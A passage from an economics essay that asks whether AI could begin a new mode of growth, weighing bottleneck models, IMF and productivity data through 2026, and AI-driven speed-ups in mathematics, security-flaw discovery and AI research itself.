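Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, growth per person rises only from about 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

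In the slower simulation, output looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3 per cent of tasks stay human forever. Growth then explodes in the first case and falls towards half a per cent a year in the second. An economist watching only output could not tell until late this century whether a new mode was coming.

The historical part of their work gives a reason to treat machine intelligence as part of the industrial mode. They estimate that without further automation after 1950, 87 per cent of American productivity growth since then would not have happened. If so, the industrial economy has long grown by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. AI would be the latest stage of that process. But they estimated how many tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve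 the assumed rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones describes an even less dramatic future in an interview published by Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026). AI could be the next of the general-purpose technologies that may have kept American incomes growing by 2 per cent a year, and could sustain that rate for another fifty years. Growth would slow without AI, but AI would not start a new mode if that requires a step change in doubling time.

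Jones presents this scenario as one of two extremes, the other being an explosion in growth. He sees no reason why growth could not become significantly faster within 25 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* states that machines would first have to take over the vast majority of the weak links.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

People who expect faster growth mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In a real economy the scarcest task is also the most profitable one to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that companies could expand by investing more, and no way for AI to improve AI in particular. Coey admits that suggesting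 such additions is much easier than building them into a working model.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection about timing. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they assume, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

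Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, caring for a confused patient at night and playing professional sport. A shortage of electricians limits how many buildings an economy can finish. A shortage of footballers doesn't hold back other production, though sport could take up a large share of spending and so hold down measured growth. Only tasks like the electrician's are weak links in the sense of the phone example, and robots could in principle learn them.

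Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many arguments against explosive growth don't say how much growth a given bottleneck would allow. This is often fair, since a bottleneck that caps growth at 300 per cent a year would still allow 30 per cent. They take regulation more seriously, because governments could restrict the development or use of AI, but they doubt that governments could do so for long without lasting global cooperation. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

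A few years of fast growth would not show that AI had started a new mode either. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the American economy is growing by 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double in five years. But output in 2030 is only 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, which is less than half a doubling. The scenario also leaves out advances in robots, so it doesn't show whether growth could continue once machines had taken over most office work.

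| Criterion | What machine intelligence would have to do | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Step in doubling time | Raise world growth at least threefold and keep it there for several doublings | Whether human tasks end the boom too early, and whether accelerating growth would ever settle |
| New loop, strict version | Let output raise an input that it has never raised before | Whether machine labour is a new input, and whether the loop already began with the computer |
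| New loop, looser version | Do enough of the work for investment in machines to set the growth rate | Whether "enough" means every essential task |
| Faster production of innovations | Expand research faster than ideas get harder to find, for several doublings | Whether the software, chip and spending loops are strong enough together |
| Faster spread of innovations | Spread skills in a way that also moves the frontier faster | Whether cheap copying brings more than a one-off gain |
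| New transmission of information | Pass on skills by copying files, which trained models already do | Whether this criterion has anything to do with growth |

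## What the record up to late 2026 shows

World output grew no faster in 2025 and 2026 than before the pandemic. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates growth of 3.5 per cent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 per cent for 2026, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

| Output | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
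|---|---|---|
| World, 2000–2019 | 3.6 per cent | 19 years |
| World, 2025 | 3.5 per cent | 20 years |
| World, 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 per cent | 22 years |
| World, 2027 (forecast) | 3.4 per cent | 20 years |
| United States, 2026 (forecast) | 2.3 per cent | 30 years |
| United States, third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.3 per cent | 16 years |

Even a threefold step, the lowest plausible threshold for a new mode, would need world growth of about 10 per cent.

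### American output and productivity

The last row of the table, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), looks more like a break, but quarterly growth is very erratic. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives rates of 0.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent for the second and 0.2 per cent for the fourth. The bureau first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 per cent, and a single revision added nearly a percentage point.

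Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether technology has changed growth, because total output also rises when people work more. American businesses outside farming produced 2.4 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's earlier estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

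Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. This improvement only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 per cent. Productivity grew just as fast during the computer boom of the late 1990s, and that boom faded within a few years. The recent period began three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

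Workers' share of output looks more unusual. It fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus suggested watching for a rise in the share going to owners of capital, and a fall in workers' share is what such a rise would look like. But workers' share was falling long before current AI systems existed, and high profits can have other causes, such as expensive oil. More than half of output still goes to people for their work, so the economy is very far from full automation.

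### Why flat growth is weak evidence

A small sector can grow very fast for years before it noticeably affects total growth. If a sector made up 1 per cent of world output and doubled every two years, while everything else grew by 3.1 per cent a year, it would at first add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, which is no more than the fall in growth between 2025 and 2026. After five years it would add about 1.8 points, which economists would probably notice. If it started at 0.1 per cent of output, reaching that point would take about seven years longer.

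The figures for 2026 are therefore good evidence that no process growing this fast already makes up a large part of the economy, but they are almost no evidence against a process that is still small. If growth is still flat in the mid-2030s, that will be much stronger evidence against one.

Other events also obscure the effect of AI. The IMF's forecasts assume that oil costs nearly 41 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025 because of the war with Iran. Its economists say that the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage, so growth might have been noticeably slower without AI.

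A few years of strong growth wouldn't show that AI has made the economy more productive. The IMF describes the boom so far as a rise in demand, as companies pay for chips, data centres and other equipment. *IMF: Global Growth Falls to 3.1 Per Cent* (Hou 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that it is not yet clear whether the boom will also raise productivity. Building a data centre adds to measured output even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. The growth could therefore come from investment in AI that never pays off.

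In his Epoch AI interview, Trammell gives another reason to expect a delay, using an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. She had to email him about a technical question and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn the terms the model had used before the call, so it was quicker to do both herself. If much office work is like this, a model that can do half of somebody's tasks may save no time. The gain comes when it can do the other half too, so the effects on growth would start later and more suddenly than one would expect from counting automated tasks.

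### Mathematics

The production of innovations has changed much more than output has, and the clearest example is mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published in early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's Claude models.

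The annual rate is nearly 70 times the average for 1992 to 2025, and possibly higher. This is about as large as the speed-up in world product between farming and industry, but it has lasted only six months. It also can't continue on the same list, since the remaining 68 problems would run out in just over a year. Part of the surge may be a one-off gain from solving a backlog of problems that were within reach of existing methods. Whether mathematics has a lastingly higher growth rate depends on whether the new results lead to further questions and answers at the same pace.

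Results have also become very cheap. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from a model it had given about 4,000 major open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000, the total would have been $4 million, or about $17,000 per full solution, which is far less than a mathematician's annual salary in most rich countries.

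Less famous problems give a rough idea of the pace before this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. That figure is somewhat too high, because some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed.

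Forecasts far exceed the results so far. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of 2026 people would have at least a million proven conjectures and solutions to about 99 per cent of current questions. *On mass-produced math* implies that, two months later, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. These were major problems and presumably harder than average, but the gap is still very large.

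### Software flaws and faster algorithms

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records from three areas, including mathematics. The sharpest change is in the discovery of software security flaws.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
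| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

Flaws in Microsoft's products were appearing at about two and a half times the 2025 rate, yet AI is credited with helping to find only about 1 per cent of them. Either many people use AI without saying so, or much of the increase comes from people searching harder. Spending probably matters too. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in free use of one of its models for finding and fixing flaws.

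The number of discoveries can also rise much faster than their consequences. One database recorded 45 per cent more software flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers had used. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second increase may eventually match the first. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

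In the third area, making algorithms more efficient, the analysis finds no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Gurobi, which solves planning problems for businesses, improved by 13 per cent in one recent yearly release and by less than 1 per cent in the latest. This is odd, because in January 2026 researchers used a language model to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost, and one would expect many others to have done the same.

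### Fields that need experiments

Most of these gains are in fields where answers are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run an attack on a test machine to see whether it works. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work on qualitative grounds, so there is no single number for a model to improve or for an analyst to plot. A speed-up in those fields would therefore be harder to achieve and to detect.

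Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. Suppose a new drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials. If AI made the design instant, the project would take eight years instead of ten, and a company could finish 25 per cent more projects in the same time. A larger gain would have to come from better choices, so that fewer trials fail, or from replacing the trials.

Charles Jones makes a similar point about his own research in the interview that McDowell published. A computer chip now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but he guesses that computers have made him perhaps twice as productive, because he still has to decide which theory to test. Unlike older computers, AI could help with that decision. Jones thinks AI could also help design better robots for physical work, but that building and testing them might take a decade.

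The new mathematics may eventually matter for other fields too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in processing signals, but the improvement is far too small to be worth deploying. Aaronson still has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them. There are historical reasons to agree, but the delay could be long, and nobody has measured any effect on output yet.

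### The spread of skills and equipment

Anyone with access to a model can now use skills that once took years to learn. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious flaws overnight, and had a complete working attack by morning. Mathematicians also seem to have changed how they work within months. In July 2026 they posted 743 papers on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, to the main preprint server, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, but the increase suggests very rapid adoption of AI.

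Personal computers, by comparison, took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and the internet took six. The comparison is biased in AI's favor because mathematicians already had the computers and internet connections they needed. Adoption by one profession is also much easier than adoption by a whole country's businesses.

The equipment behind the models is spreading less evenly. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI-related equipment. Growth has become more concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95 per cent of it, down from 54 in the IMF's April report. The IMF attributes this to differences in how much countries gain from demand for AI and lose from the war. If the benefits of AI stay in a few countries, a new mode will appear later in world product than in those countries' own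 figures, much as happened with British industry.

### AI research on AI

A self-sustaining loop would require AI to make AI research faster, and there is little public evidence on how much it does. The best long-running data come from an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Competitors have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, halving it about every nine months. AI systems have contributed five of the improvements, which make up a fairly small share of the total. Progress has been steadier since September 2025, possibly because some competitors used AI without saying so. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, was reassured, at least for the short term, by how little the contest had gained from so much computing.

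Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to improve algorithms, sped up one important step in training its Gemini models by 23 per cent. This cut total training time by 1 per cent. The step must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, because the rest of the training process would have taken as long as before.

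OpenAI reports a larger gain. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored a training process that made the company's models generate text over 15 per cent more efficiently, which is about a fifth of a doubling. But one announcement can show only one round of the loop, and no public data show whether later rounds bring gains at least as large.

Trammell suggests one reason large numbers of AI researchers might add less than expected. A factory can bring in more and more engineers to speed up an assembly line, but there is a limit to what they can achieve in the next five minutes. People also divide large projects badly because each of them understands only a small part. He adds that this could make current models too pessimistic, because a larger AI system could take in more of a project at once, which would remove a constraint that has always slowed human research.

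The public record probably understates what happens inside AI companies. They have commercial reasons to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much the public version of its Fable 5 model can help develop advanced language models. Outsiders who enter open contests may therefore be using weaker tools than the companies' own staff.

The evidence on algorithms is also several months old, which matters more here than in most fields. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* found only weak signs of faster progress on the most famous lists of mathematical problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of those lists, was still open then.
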